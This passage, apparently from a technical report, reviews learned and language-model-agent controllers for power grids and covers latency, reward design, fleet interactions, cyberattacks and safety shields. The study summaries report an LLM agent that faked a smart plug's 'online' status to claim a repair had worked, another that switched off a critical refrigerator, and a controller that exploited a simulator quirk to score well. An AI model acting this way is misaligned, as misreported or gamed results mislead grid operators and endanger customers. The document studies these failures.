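Al-Refai and colleagues first trained the policies to imitate a conventional controller, because random policies rarely kept the simulated grid stable. They then trained them with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and periodically averaged the ten networks so that each generator could benefit from what the others had learned. They tested the policies on eight faults, three of them absent from training, and ran each fault three times, clearing it after 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 seconds. The grid stabilised in all 24 trials. On average, it settled in 72% less time than under a conventional central controller, and the policies used between a seventh and a fourteenth of the control power. One decision took about 0.56 milliseconds, well within the simulator's 10-millisecond step.

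The 24 trials, all on one simulated grid, are good evidence that a learned controller can be fast enough, but they provide little information about how often it would fail. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 24 would mean, with 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is below about 12%. But the same few faults appeared several times, so the trials support a weaker conclusion than that.

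For slower voltage control on local networks, the gain from learning can be small. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to control the charging and discharging of electric cars on a simulated 34-bus feeder. In normal conditions, the policy performed about as well as a standard controller that adjusts power according to a fixed voltage curve. During heavy overloading, its voltage recovery came within 10% of the standard controller's, but it put more weight on keeping the cars charged and available.

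*As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes an AI controller that Sandia National Laboratories in the US has tested on real equipment. The software forecasts demand and available power and coordinates inverters, batteries and other distributed energy resources. Engineers first connected it to commercial inverters and battery hardware in a laboratory, while a computer simulated the rest of the grid in real time. This let them check whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late, which ordinary simulations often leave out.

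The team then tested the controller at two sites in Lubbock, Texas: a wind research facility and a university microgrid (a small local network) that includes a data centre. They compared one day with the controller to one day without it. Voltage at the site is typically about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Weather and demand can differ between two days, so this comparison is fairly weak evidence for the size of the effect. Sandia gives no response times and does not describe a test in which faults spread from one device to the next.

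The table compares the conditions of the main experiments.

| Experiment | Equipment controlled | Relays and tripping | Test conditions compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Transmission lines | Overloaded lines trip at random, more often at higher loading | New random cases drawn from the same kinds of fault |
| Sami and colleagues | Transmission lines | The most overloaded line trips at each step | New cases produced in the same way |
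| Al-Refai and colleagues | Storage at large generators | The faulted line opens after a set delay | Five faults from training and three new ones |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues | Transmission lines, substations, generators and storage | Lines trip after a long overload, or at once above 200% | New weeks on the same grid with the same kind of outage |
| Sandia National Laboratories | DERs | Not described | Simulated disturbances, then normal operation in the field |

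Only Sandia's controller acted on distributed energy resources (DERs). None of the four simulations included power stations that disconnect because of high voltage, which is how the Spanish cascade spread.

### Language models that carry out actions

Some experimental language models work as agents, which take actions instead of only advising operators. An agent is a language model in a loop. Software sends the model a task, a list of tools and the history so far. The model returns a request, such as to run a simulation or open a switch. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model.

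The total delay depends on how often the loop runs. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, defines it as

time to a verified answer = sum over all rounds of (model time + tool time + checking time).

If each round took 5 seconds for the model, 1 second for the tool and 1 second for the check, three rounds would take 21 seconds. In one of the tutorial's tests, an agent scheduled electric-car charging by calling an optimiser. The agent took about 30 seconds to produce the same schedule that the optimiser alone found in less than a second. Unlike the optimiser, the agent could accept requests in ordinary language, which is convenient for planning but less useful when a line has just tripped. Without the optimiser, the language models left at least 7.5 times as much energy undelivered.

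*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) notes that the model has no information about how much time has passed unless the software writes it into the input. An agent could therefore spend a minute refining a plan that had to take effect within 20 seconds.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) reports the fastest results. Its system uses a language model to plan a sequence of actions. It then tries the plan on a copy of the simulated grid and reverses it if the result is no better. The system could operate switches, reduce customers' demand and add batteries, although operators could not install batteries on a real grid within seconds. The tests used three networks with between 14 and 69 buses and up to 29 broken limits at once. Four of the six language models solved every case, while the two smallest solved 63% and 44%. The fastest model took less than 6 seconds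 on average, and two larger ones took more than 16.

In Spain, 19 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the first trips in Badajoz. Suppose measurements take 4 seconds to arrive and a command takes 3 seconds to reach the inverters. An agent that plans for 6 seconds would then act 13 seconds after the Granada trip, 6 seconds before the first trips in Badajoz. An agent that plans for 16 seconds would act after 23 seconds, when the peninsula was already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Planning might well take longer on the real grid, which is far larger than the test networks. In Texas in 2021, operators had several minutes, so either agent would have been fast enough.

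In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested nine language models as controllers of distributed energy resources. Each model managed a simulated home with an electric-car battery, heating, medical equipment and other devices before, during and after a power cut. The home ran on real home-automation software, and each model had a 600-second limit. They varied the warning time, the faults and the instructions across 810 runs. With the original instructions, the two best models repaired 94% and 96% of the faulty devices after the power returned, while the weakest repaired 20%.

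Some of the mistakes would be dangerous on a larger scale. One model turned off a refrigerator labeled as critical. Another could not reconnect a smart plug, so it sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online" and then used that status as proof that the repair had worked. A grid operator who relied on such a report would believe equipment was available when it was not.

An agent has more time when restoring supply after a fault. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five language models on this task in 800 simulated cases. Relays have already isolated the damaged section, and the agent has up to 240 minutes to reconnect the remaining customers by operating switches. An agent scores 0 if it matches the best known plan and 1 if it does no better than taking no action.

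Lower scores are better. At least half of each model's attempts scored 0, but the worst 5% scored between 0.81 and 1. When the information about the fault was unreliable, the best language model averaged 0.089, compared with 0.054 for an idealised version of the conventional restoration software and 0.060 for a simple rule that took the best-looking step each time. The models had at most 24 billion parameters and were much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which might do better.

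A separate check in the simulator rejected 15,706 of the proposed actions, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit. Only this check prevented unsafe switching. Models can also fail by doing too little. In the runs that *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) scored under its strict rules, none of the language models used the tools for correcting broken limits, so all the initial violations remained.

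### When the reward leaves out voltage

The Spanish blackout shows why the reward has to cover more than one quantity. Load shedding raised the frequency but made the overvoltage worse. A learned controller could repeat this mistake if its designers rewarded it only for keeping frequency close to normal.

Take the earlier example of a 50 Hz grid with 30 GVA of generators and an average inertia constant of 4 seconds. Frequency has fallen to 49.4 Hz, and the grid is short of 1.2 GW, so frequency will fall by another 0.25 Hz in the next second. The voltage at an important 400 kV substation is 431 kV, and nearby solar plants disconnect at 435 kV. The controller can take one of three actions:

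- Shed 1.2 GW of load. This ends the shortage, but the disconnected customers had been absorbing 140 MVAr. If voltage rises by 1 kV for every 28 MVAr of lost absorption, as it did near Granada, it will rise by 5 kV.
- Discharge batteries at 0.6 GW and have inverters absorb 112 MVAr. This halves the shortage and lowers the voltage by 4 kV.
- Do nothing.

The first reward in the table is −|50 − f|, where f is the frequency after one second. The second also subtracts 0.1 for every kilovolt above 420 kV.

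| Action | Frequency after 1 s | Voltage | Reward for frequency only | Reward with voltage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed load | 49.400 Hz | 436 kV | **−0.600** | −2.200 |
| Batteries and inverters | 49.275 Hz | 427 kV | −0.725 | **−1.425** |
| Do nothing | 49.150 Hz | 431 kV | −0.850 | −1.950 |

Shedding load earns the highest frequency reward, but it also pushes the voltage past 435 kV. If 2.4 GW of solar plants then disconnect, frequency falls by 0.5 Hz in the next second, to 48.9 Hz. If the controller had used the batteries and inverters instead, frequency would have fallen only to 49.15 Hz.

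Adding a voltage penalty changes the choice only if the penalty exceeds about 0.014 per kilovolt. Below that, shedding load still scores best. The designers therefore have to decide how many hertz should count the same as one kilovolt, which depends on how close the nearest plants are to tripping.

A simulator that includes the overvoltage relays could also prevent the mistake. With the relays included, the frequency rewards over both seconds add up to −1.700 for shedding load and −1.575 for using the batteries and inverters. If later rewards count fully, the controller can learn that shedding is worse even without a voltage penalty. Without the relays, the simulated frequency stays at 49.4 Hz after shedding, the total for shedding is −1.200, and shedding looks best however long the controller trains.

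The controller by Al-Refai and colleagues has both gaps. Frequency dominates its reward, which has no term for voltage, and its simulator does not calculate how voltage changes. It controls storage and can't disconnect customers, so it could not make exactly this mistake. But its perfect record in 24 trials doesn't show how it would affect an overvoltage cascade.

Other rewards can mislead in less obvious ways. In Sami and colleagues' printed formula, the reward rises when more load is lost. This is probably a misprint, because they describe the opposite and their best controller reduced lost load, but a program with the same sign error would reward a controller for blackouts. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used software to rewrite their agents' instructions automatically. With the new instructions, one of the best models had 28% of the car battery left when the power returned, up from 20%,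 but it met only 62% of the critical demand during the power cut, down from 84%.

A controller can also score well by exploiting a quirk of the simulator. The 2026 L2RPN contest cancels a simulated attack on a region if one of the lines that can be attacked there is already disconnected. Krame Kadurha and colleagues kept one such line disconnected in each region. Across their 764 scenarios, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. On a real grid, the same policy would give up spare capacity without making storms any less likely. The researchers disclosed the trick, but training could produce a similar one without the designers noticing.

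Engineers can avoid choosing a penalty for each violation by keeping safety limits out of the reward. *PowerZooJax* (2026) does this in a training task with four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads on a 141-bus feeder. The reward measures only how much energy the network wastes, and separate totals count voltage and overload violations. Engineers can then require the violations to stay below a set level, however much energy the controller might save by exceeding it. The task uses 30-minute steps, so it represents everyday operation. An emergency version would need much shorter steps and a model of the relays that disconnect plants.

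## When many controllers respond to the same signal

A controller that works well alone can destabilise a grid when thousands of copies of it, or several competing fleets, respond to the same measurement or price. For example, every device that corrects frequency reacts to the same error at almost the same moment, and if the combined correction is too large or too late, it becomes a new disturbance.

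### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose a fleet of batteries corrects frequency in proportion to its deviation from normal, but acts on a measurement that is τ seconds old. By the swing equation,

M × rate of change of frequency = −K × (deviation τ seconds earlier).

K is the fleet's response in GW per Hz. M = 2 × H × S ÷ f0 is the shortage, in GW, that makes frequency fall by 1 Hz a second.

Because of the delay, the fleet goes on pushing after frequency has recovered, so frequency overshoots. If the delay equals a quarter of the period of the resulting swing, the fleet pushes hardest just as frequency passes its normal value, and the swings never shrink. With no other damping, the grid is stable only if

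τ < (π ÷ 2) × M ÷ K.

*Taming Instabilities in Power Grid Networks by Decentralized Control* (Schäfer, Grabow and colleagues, 2015) derives a more general form of this limit and shows that it holds for a network of any shape.

For the 50 Hz grid with 30 GVA of generators and an H of 4 seconds, M is 4.8 GW·s/Hz. A fleet that changes its power by 3 GW per Hz of frequency deviation can therefore tolerate a delay of about 2.5 seconds, or 1.3 seconds with half the inertia. The table shows what happens if this grid loses 1.5 GW and only the fleet responds. Frequency should settle at 49.5 Hz, where the fleet supplies the missing power.

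| Delay | Lowest frequency | Next peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 49.43 Hz after 2.8 s | 49.51 Hz after 6 s | Settles quickly |
| 2 seconds | 49.13 Hz after 3.6 s | 49.77 Hz after 7.9 s | Swings shrink slowly |
| 4 seconds | 48.50 Hz after 5.6 s | 51.31 Hz after 12.8 s | Swings grow |

In practice, load shedding would begin during the first swing in the last case.

The limit applies to the combined response of all fleets. A single fleet giving 0.5 GW per Hz could tolerate a delay of 15 seconds, but six such fleets together could tolerate only 2.5 seconds. Each company could test its own fleet, find a large margin and still contribute to an unstable grid. If commands took 8 seconds to reach the fleets, their combined response would have to stay below about 0.9 GW per Hz.

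Equipment that responds without delay lets the grid tolerate longer delays in other equipment. If other devices immediately supplied 0.5 GW per Hz, the 3 GW per Hz fleet could tolerate a delay of 2.8 seconds instead of 2.5. If they supplied more than 3 GW per Hz, no delay could cause this instability.

Shorter delays can cause a different problem because generators swing against one another. Schäfer and colleagues simulated one power producer with three consumers, all adjusting their power in response to frequency. A delay of about 1 second made the grid unstable because the corrections arrived in step with its natural swings. Averaging the frequency over 2 seconds removed this instability but lowered the upper limit on the delay from about 8.7 to 8 seconds. *Time delay effects in the control of synchronous electricity grids* (2019) models delay in the slower central control that returns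 frequency to normal and suggests that delays may matter more as grids lose inertia.

The evidence on delayed fleets comes from equations and simulations, but hydroelectric plants have caused similar swings on real grids. When a governor opens a turbine's gate, the water takes time to speed up, and power briefly falls before it rises. A governor that reacts too quickly can therefore make a swing grow. *Research on Damping Control Index of Ultra-Low-Frequency Oscillation* (2020) describes a 2016 test in Yunnan, China, during which frequency swung by 0.1 Hz either way for nearly half an hour. Grid staff had no established remedy and found one by trial and error.

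In a more serious case in central Tibet in January 2015, frequency swung between 47.63 and 52.24 Hz, and relays shed 94 MW of load. After 19 swings, two generating units tripped because their governors were running out of oil pressure. Engineers in south-west China later retuned the governors of 126 hydroelectric units to prevent such swings, although such retuning usually weakens a grid's ability to correct frequency.

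### Batteries that follow the same price

In Belgium, companies can earn money by helping to balance the grid, for example by generating more than they scheduled during a shortage. Elia, the system operator, publishes a new price every minute to guide these reactions. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) reports that small heat and power plants at greenhouses began responding to the live figures in 2012 and supplied up to 200 MW of support. Imbalances on the Belgian grid have since returned to their 2009 level, despite far more wind and solar power.

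Batteries react faster, and companies settle their accounts on the average over each quarter-hour, so a battery operator can wait until the last few minutes, when the final price is easier to predict. Batteries that run only for the last three minutes have to inject 500 MW to average 100 MW over the quarter-hour. According to Tolstrup and colleagues, simultaneous reactions can cause large power swings within the quarter-hour, and Elia is considering limits on how fast batteries may change their output.

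*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens as more batteries respond to the same price. It uses Belgian market data from 2023 and gives each battery one rule: discharge at full power above one price, charge at full power below another, and otherwise do nothing. The price reaches the batteries about two minutes late. If the grid is short of 100 MW and 300 MW of batteries respond, they create a surplus of 200 MW, but the price they receive still reflects the shortage.

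With 200 MW of batteries, the system operator's balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. At 450 MW and above, costs were higher than with no extra batteries, because reserves had to correct the overshoots. The owners still made money at that point, so the price gave them no reason to stop. The minute-to-minute swings largely cancelled out in the quarter-hour averages, which hid the problem. Changing the price formula made only a modest difference.

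The 450 MW figure is not a forecast for the real grid, since the simulation left out reserves shared with other countries and its batteries did not account for their own effect on the price. But the scale is realistic. oEnergetice.cz's *Batteries are no longer just an add-on* reports that Belgian batteries supplied 640 MW in one hour in August 2026, although not all of them necessarily follow the balancing price. Switzerland has also rewarded helpful deviations since 2026, according to Swissgrid's *Balancing roadmap*.

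### Reconnecting and recharging together

Devices that disconnect together often have the same waiting time, so they may also reconnect together. If 2 GW of solar inverters trip on the example grid and all reconnect five minutes later, they create a surplus of 2 GW, and frequency starts to rise at 0.42 Hz a second. By then, operators may have replaced the lost power from other sources, which makes the surplus harder to absorb.

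Batteries create a similar problem when they recharge. Suppose 1 GW of batteries supports the grid for 30 seconds and then immediately starts charging at full power. The grid loses 1 GW of supply and gains 1 GW of demand. This 2 GW change is larger than the 1.5 GW loss the batteries might have been responding to.

Nordic system operators limit this effect in their rules for a fast reserve. Fingrid's *Fast frequency reserve* explains that they buy this reserve according to how much inertia the grid has. ENTSO-E's *Technical Requirements for Fast Frequency Reserve Provision in the Nordic Synchronous Area* (2021) caps recharging at 25% of the capacity a provider sells. In the example, the cap reduces the change from 2 GW to 1.25 GW but lengthens recharging from 30 seconds to about two minutes. Providers that support the grid for less than 30 seconds must also reduce their output gradually, by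 at most 20% of capacity per second.

These figures for reconnection and recharging were calculated, not measured in the field. In Virginia in 2024, staff reconnected 1,500 MW of data centres by hand, which made a simultaneous return unlikely. Fully automatic reconnection would be quicker but would depend much more on the programmed delays.

### Commands that overload the local network

A company that controls home batteries may respond to a national signal without knowing how much power a particular street can carry. For example, a street transformer might have a limit of 400 kW and supply homes that are already drawing 200 kW. Two companies each control 25 batteries there, and each battery can charge at 5 kW. If one company charges its batteries, the total is 325 kW. If both do, the total is 450 kW, which overloads the transformer, although either command would have been safe alone.

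Voltage can set a tighter limit. On a sunny afternoon, rooftop solar may already have pushed the voltage on a feeder close to its maximum. A command to discharge batteries would help a grid that is short of power, but it would raise the local voltage further and could trip the solar inverters. The grid might then gain much less power than the company promised.

One remedy is to check network limits before sending commands to devices. *Resilience and Distributed Decision-making in a Renewable-rich Power Grid* (Annaswamy, 2024) describes a system of local markets in which the market for the main feeder must keep within the feeder's voltage and current limits. In a simulation with about 1,000 houses, 207 solar systems and 173 batteries, the system brought voltages closer to normal. The markets work on a timescale of minutes, so they could prepare a network for an emergency but could not check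 a command that had to take effect within a second.

Relays on the local network can also cut off reserves. If they disconnect a feeder to shed load, the grid loses the home batteries on it, just as Britain lost some of its fast reserves in August 2019.

### Controllers trained separately

A company that trains a controller in a simulator has to model everyone else's equipment, and it usually assumes that this equipment will behave as it did in the past. If several companies assume this and then introduce new controllers, each controller operates on a grid that differs from the one it was trained on.

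Suppose a controller has learned to correct 80% of any imbalance, because nobody else corrected it during training. Alone, it reduces a shortage of 100 MW to 20 MW in one step. Two such controllers acting together correct 160 MW and leave a surplus of 60 MW, which then becomes a shortage of 36 MW, so the swings shrink. With three, the shortage becomes a surplus of 140 MW, then a shortage of 196 MW, and the swings grow. In general, if N controllers each correct a share g of the imbalance, then

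next imbalance = current imbalance × (1 − N × g),

and the swings die out only if N × g is less than 2. A fourth company's launch could therefore destabilise a market in which three controllers had worked well for years.

The Belgian simulation shows a simple version of this problem. Bruninx and colleagues set their batteries' price thresholds using real prices from 2022, which the simulated fleet had not affected. As the fleet grew, it changed the prices, but the batteries did not learn and their thresholds stayed the same. Bruninx and colleagues note that earlier research on better controllers, including some that used reinforcement learning, mostly considered one market participant at a time.

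There is even less evidence about emergencies. Al-Refai and colleagues trained their ten storage controllers as a group, whereas competing companies would probably train theirs separately. A better test would be to train several controllers separately, put them on the same simulated grid, and then retrain one without giving the others any information about the change.

### Shared software and remote access

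Spreading power over many small devices protects a grid only if the devices fail independently. Suppose a company controls 10,000 batteries of 10 kW each, or 100 MW in total, and each battery has a 1% chance of being unavailable. If the failures are independent, the company will almost always be missing between 0.7 and 1.3 MW. If instead the batteries are unavailable because they all depend on one server that is down 1% of the time, the company loses the full 100 MW whenever the server fails. The average loss is 1 MW in both cases, but a system operator needs much larger reserves to cover the second.

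Devices can share a weakness in several ways. The German solar systems had the same frequency setting, and the Californian inverters made the same measurement error. A faulty update can reach every device from one manufacturer, even if different companies control the devices. Fleets that use the same learned controller could misjudge the same unusual situation at the same moment, even if the controller runs on separate servers.

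Many small devices can cause a large disturbance. Annaswamy gives the example of 600,000 air-conditioning units of 1.5 kW each, which together could change demand by 900 MW. Smith (2026) explains in *Securing the Grid's Edge* that distributed energy resources are also harder to protect from attack than central power stations because they contain small computers and are spread across many sites.

On 29 December 2025, during a period of cold and snowstorms, attackers targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer security incident response team, describes the attacks as coordinated and purely destructive. The farms kept generating electricity, but the distribution network's operator lost communication with them and could no longer control them remotely. The attackers also targeted a heat and power plant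 that serves almost half a million customers, but did not interrupt its heat supply.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed a second attack that month, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attack stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the plant's operators responded quickly and customers did not lose heat. It was possible partly because of a network configuration that is common among Polish organisations. CERT Polska believes many organisations in other countries use the same configuration.

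Losing remote control caused no power shortage in Poland, but it could have done more harm during a cascade. If voltage had been rising as it did in Spain, the network's operator could not have told the affected farms to absorb more reactive power. The farms could have helped only through settings already stored at each site.

AI can help detect attacks, but it also gives attackers another target. Saman Zonouz, who leads a research laboratory on this subject, argues in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that a grid should keep operating safely when an AI system fails or comes under attack. For a fleet of batteries, this means that each battery should have a safe local rule to follow if it loses the central controller.

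### What the remedies cost

Random delays are a simple way to keep devices from reconnecting or recharging together. If 2 GW of inverters return at random times over ten minutes, the grid has to absorb only about 200 MW a minute, but other sources must supply about 170 MWh until all the inverters are back. Random delays are less suitable for the first response to a falling frequency. A random delay of up to 2 seconds adds 1 second on average, which uses up much of the margin in the delay example. Giving devices slightly different frequency thresholds, as Germany did, spreads out their response without slowing each device.

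A fleet can also respond less strongly. ENTSO-E's *Technical Requirements for Frequency Containment Reserve Provision in the Nordic Synchronous Area* (2025) defines droop as the change in frequency, as a percentage of normal, divided by the resulting change in output, as a share of maximum power. A 6 GW fleet with a droop of 4% gives

K = 6 ÷ (0.04 × 50) = 3 GW per Hz.

Raising the droop to 8% halves the response and doubles the tolerable delay to about 5 seconds. But after a loss of 1.5 GW, frequency settles at 49.0 Hz instead of 49.5 Hz, much closer to the threshold for load shedding.

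The Nordic rules require every provider of this reserve to show that its equipment does not destabilise the grid, and to repeat the assessment every five years or after a significant change. The assessment catches a badly tuned controller before it enters service. However, a system operator has up to three months to decide on a complete application, so a company that often retrains its controller could spend much of the year waiting for approval. Each provider is also tested separately, so the system operator still has to limit the providers' combined response.

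Limiting how much capacity depends on any one component reduces the damage from a shared failure. The Nordic rules for the fast reserve allow at most 50 MW behind any single point of failure, so a 900 MW fleet would need at least 18 independent groups. This means paying for more servers and communication links. Separate servers provide little protection against an error in a program they all run, so the groups would also need different software, which costs more to write and maintain.

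Limits on ramp rate, the speed at which output changes, give other equipment time to adjust, but they also stop batteries from responding at full speed in an emergency, which is their main advantage. The Nordic rules avoid this by applying the 20% limit only when providers reduce power at the end of a response. At the start, providers must reach full power within 0.7 to 1.3 seconds, depending on the frequency at which they start. A similar exception could let Belgian batteries respond quickly to a power-station failure while making them follow prices more slowly.

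Local rules that override central commands protect the network even when the company's server sends a wrong command or can't be reached. For example, a battery might stop discharging when the voltage at its terminals is too high. The company then delivers less than it promised, so it has to keep spare batteries or the system operator has to buy more reserves. A strict rule can also block a useful command, since a transformer can often carry an overload for several minutes and a brief overload may be better than a blackout. Designers could allow a short, fixed exception for emergencies, but each device would need a trustworthy way to detect them.

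## Limits placed on a learned controller before it acts

Besides giving each device local rules, engineers can place limits between a learned controller and the equipment it controls, so that safety does not depend on the controller's own calculation. The table compares five methods.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output limit | No command changes output by more than a set amount | Separate equipment enforces the limit |
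| Simulation filter | The action breaks none of the checked limits during the simulated period | Accurate model, fresh measurements, enough time |
| Simplex switch | The grid stays where a simple controller can keep it safe | It starts in such a state, and the model is right |
| Control barrier function | A chosen quantity never crosses its limit | Accurate model, enough power to correct the fault |
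| Neural network verification | The output stays within a bound for every input in a stated range | Real inputs stay in that range |

### How the limits work

The simplest limit is a fixed cap on output. Suppose a device outside the controller caps every change at 100 MW. On the earlier example grid, a shortage of 4.8 GW makes frequency fall by 1 Hz a second, so the worst command can move frequency by only about 0.02 Hz a second. But the cap restricts useful actions as much as harmful ones, and ten controllers with the same error could together move frequency ten times as fast.

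A simulation filter, also called a shield, tests each proposed action on a model of the grid and blocks it if the result breaks a limit. It can therefore allow a large action when conditions are safe and block a small one when they are not. It does not protect against problems that it doesn't check for or that appear after the simulated period.

The Simplex design keeps a simple, proven controller ready to take over from the learned one. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies this design to a neural network that controls the voltage of a solar inverter. The simple controller is a droop controller, which adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to power. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on.

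At each control step, a decision module predicts the safety margin at the end of the step and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If no margin remains, the simple controller takes over. The neural network regains control only when the margin is large enough to last several steps at its present rate of change, which prevents rapid switching. In simulations by Damare and colleagues, the microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network.

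The proof requires the system to start in a recoverable state. This is a serious restriction during a cascade, because each power station that disconnects can reduce the number of states from which the simple controller can recover the system. The solar plants in Spain that ran at a fixed power factor also had no voltage controller to fall back on.

A control barrier function avoids an abrupt switch by correcting the command only as much as necessary. Engineers choose a function h of the grid's state x that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. An action u is acceptable if

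rate of change of h under action u ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it has to shrink more slowly as the limit approaches, and at the limit it may not shrink at all. If the inequality always holds, a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it. The filter looks for the acceptable action closest to the one the controller proposed.

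If the lower frequency limit is 49.0 Hz, then h = f − 49.0. With α(h) = 0.5 × h, frequency at 49.2 Hz may fall by at most 0.1 Hz a second, which on the example grid allows a shortage of 0.48 GW. If the grid is short of 1.2 GW, the batteries must supply at least 0.72 GW. The filter would raise a proposed 0.5 GW to 0.72 GW and leave a proposed 0.8 GW unchanged. Close to 49.0 Hz, the batteries must supply nearly the full 1.2 GW. If they can supply only 1 GW, the filter cannot stop frequency from crossing the limit.

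In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) derived a version that runs separately in each inverter and needs only the local frequency and its rate of change. On a simulated 39-bus grid, it kept frequency within limits after a sudden rise in demand that would otherwise have pushed it outside them. When two inverters reached their maximum power, frequency at one of them fell below the limit. Violations also appeared when the filter's time constant, a measure of its lag, exceeded about 0.012 seconds. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese left voltage limits, and delays in measuring frequency and adjusting power, to future work.

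*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating the rate of change of frequency directly from an inverter's frequency estimate can amplify noise. Filtering out the noise adds delay, so engineers have to design the measurement and the filter together.

Before the controller enters service, engineers use formal verification to prove a bound on the network's output for every input in a range, rather than testing many individual inputs. In a common type of network, each unit either passes on a positive value or outputs zero. For a given pattern of zero and positive outputs, the network reduces to a linear formula, but 30 units can have about a billion patterns. Exact methods rule out many patterns at once but still become slow for large networks. Faster methods calculate upper and lower bounds layer by layer, but these bounds can be much wider than the true range.

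In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) included proven bounds on constraint violations in training, so that the network learned to reduce its worst violations as well as its average error. They then verified all operating constraints on test grids of 57 to 793 buses, meaning that they proved a bound on the worst violation, though this bound can still be above zero. The networks choose economical steady outputs for generators, so the proof does not cover the seconds after a fault, when each action changes the controller's next input.

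Verifying the controller and the grid together is much harder. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) built a barrier filter for both frequency and voltage and tried to certify the complete system. They succeeded for a 2% rise in demand with a small forecast error. On a 39-bus grid, certifying 2.5 seconds of operation took about 8 minutes. On a 140-bus grid, the preparatory calculation did not finish in practical time.

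### A shield tested on line overloads

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) reports tests of a simulation filter, or shield, on a learned controller that could disconnect a line or do nothing. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked it if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. Malik compared a single "flat" policy with a hierarchical one, in which a learned upper layer chooses a goal and a lower layer carries it out.

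Malik trained all the policies on a 14-bus grid, then tested them on that grid, with and without forced line outages, and on a larger grid not used in training. Each run ended after 200 steps or when the grid collapsed. The table gives averages.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, normal | Flat | 164.3 | 92% | Not reported |
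| 14-bus, normal | Flat with shield | 187.6 | 89% | Not reported |
| 14-bus, line outage | Flat | 50.4 | 121% | 0 |
| 14-bus, line outage | Flat with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| 14-bus, line outage | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

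After a line outage, the shield tripled the time that the flat policy survived. The shield was supposed to keep lines below 98% of their limits, but they still reached 114% on average. This is probably because the shield replaced blocked actions with "do nothing" and had no alternative when doing nothing was also unsafe.

The hierarchical controller did much better, but the shield blocked only one of its actions in every four runs. Malik does not report how that controller performed after an outage without the shield, so the shield's contribution in that case is unknown. On the large grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, even the flat policy with no shield. The clearest benefit there was that the hierarchical controller's peak loading fell from 98% to 87%.

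The shield checked only line loading, so it would have passed an action that caused an overvoltage. Malik says it adds negligible computation compared with the simulator's own calculations but gives no timings. The paper also shows signs of haste. It describes the large grid as having 118 buses and 59 lines, too few to link all the buses together, and still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures.

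### Predicting the voltage at every relay

Albustami and Taha developed a check for overvoltage cascades. For each event on a list, such as a plant trip or a block of customers disconnecting, their method predicts the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the next second or two. It then calculates

share of margin used = voltage rise at the relay ÷ (trip setting − present voltage).

Suppose a relay trips at 110% of normal voltage and now measures 108%, leaving a margin of 2 percentage points. An event that raises the voltage by 1.2 points uses 60% of that margin. If another plant then trips and adds 1 point, the two increases together use 110% of the margin, so the method predicts that this relay will trip too. It repeats the calculation with each newly affected plant until it predicts no more relay trips.

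The method uses the voltage where the relay measures it, which may be behind a transformer. If the relay's setting or measurement is uncertain, the method uses the worst value in the possible range. A relay that might already be at its trip point gets the label "insufficient data" instead of a certificate of safety. For dangerous events, an optimiser searches for the cheapest combination of fast reactive-power actions that keeps every relay below its setting. The optimiser accounts for how quickly each device can respond.

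Albustami and Taha checked the predictions against detailed simulations of four benchmark grids with 14 to 2,244 buses. They also built a 2,000-bus grid with weaknesses like Spain's. In the main simulation of that grid, solar and wind plants gradually reduced their output by 708 MW. The first plant tripped after 15 seconds, and the area separated from its neighbours 4 seconds later. When the plants controlled their voltage, none tripped.

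| Result | Four benchmark grids | 2,000-bus grid, stressed state |
|---|---|---|
| Events screened | 185 | 74 |
| Dangerous events | 55 | 33 |
| Dangerous events flagged | 55 | 33 |
| Safe events flagged by mistake | 5 | 11 |
| Events certified safe | 122 | 25 |
| Certified plants that tripped | 0 | 0 |
| Time to screen the whole list | 0.4 to 71 seconds per grid | 220 seconds |

These results are encouraging because missing a dangerous event is the worst error such a check can make. The method was less accurate at predicting how far a cascade would spread. On the benchmarks it correctly predicted 372 individual plant trips and wrongly predicted another 264, mostly late in the cascade. The simulations also used the same grid models as the method, so they could not reveal errors in those models.

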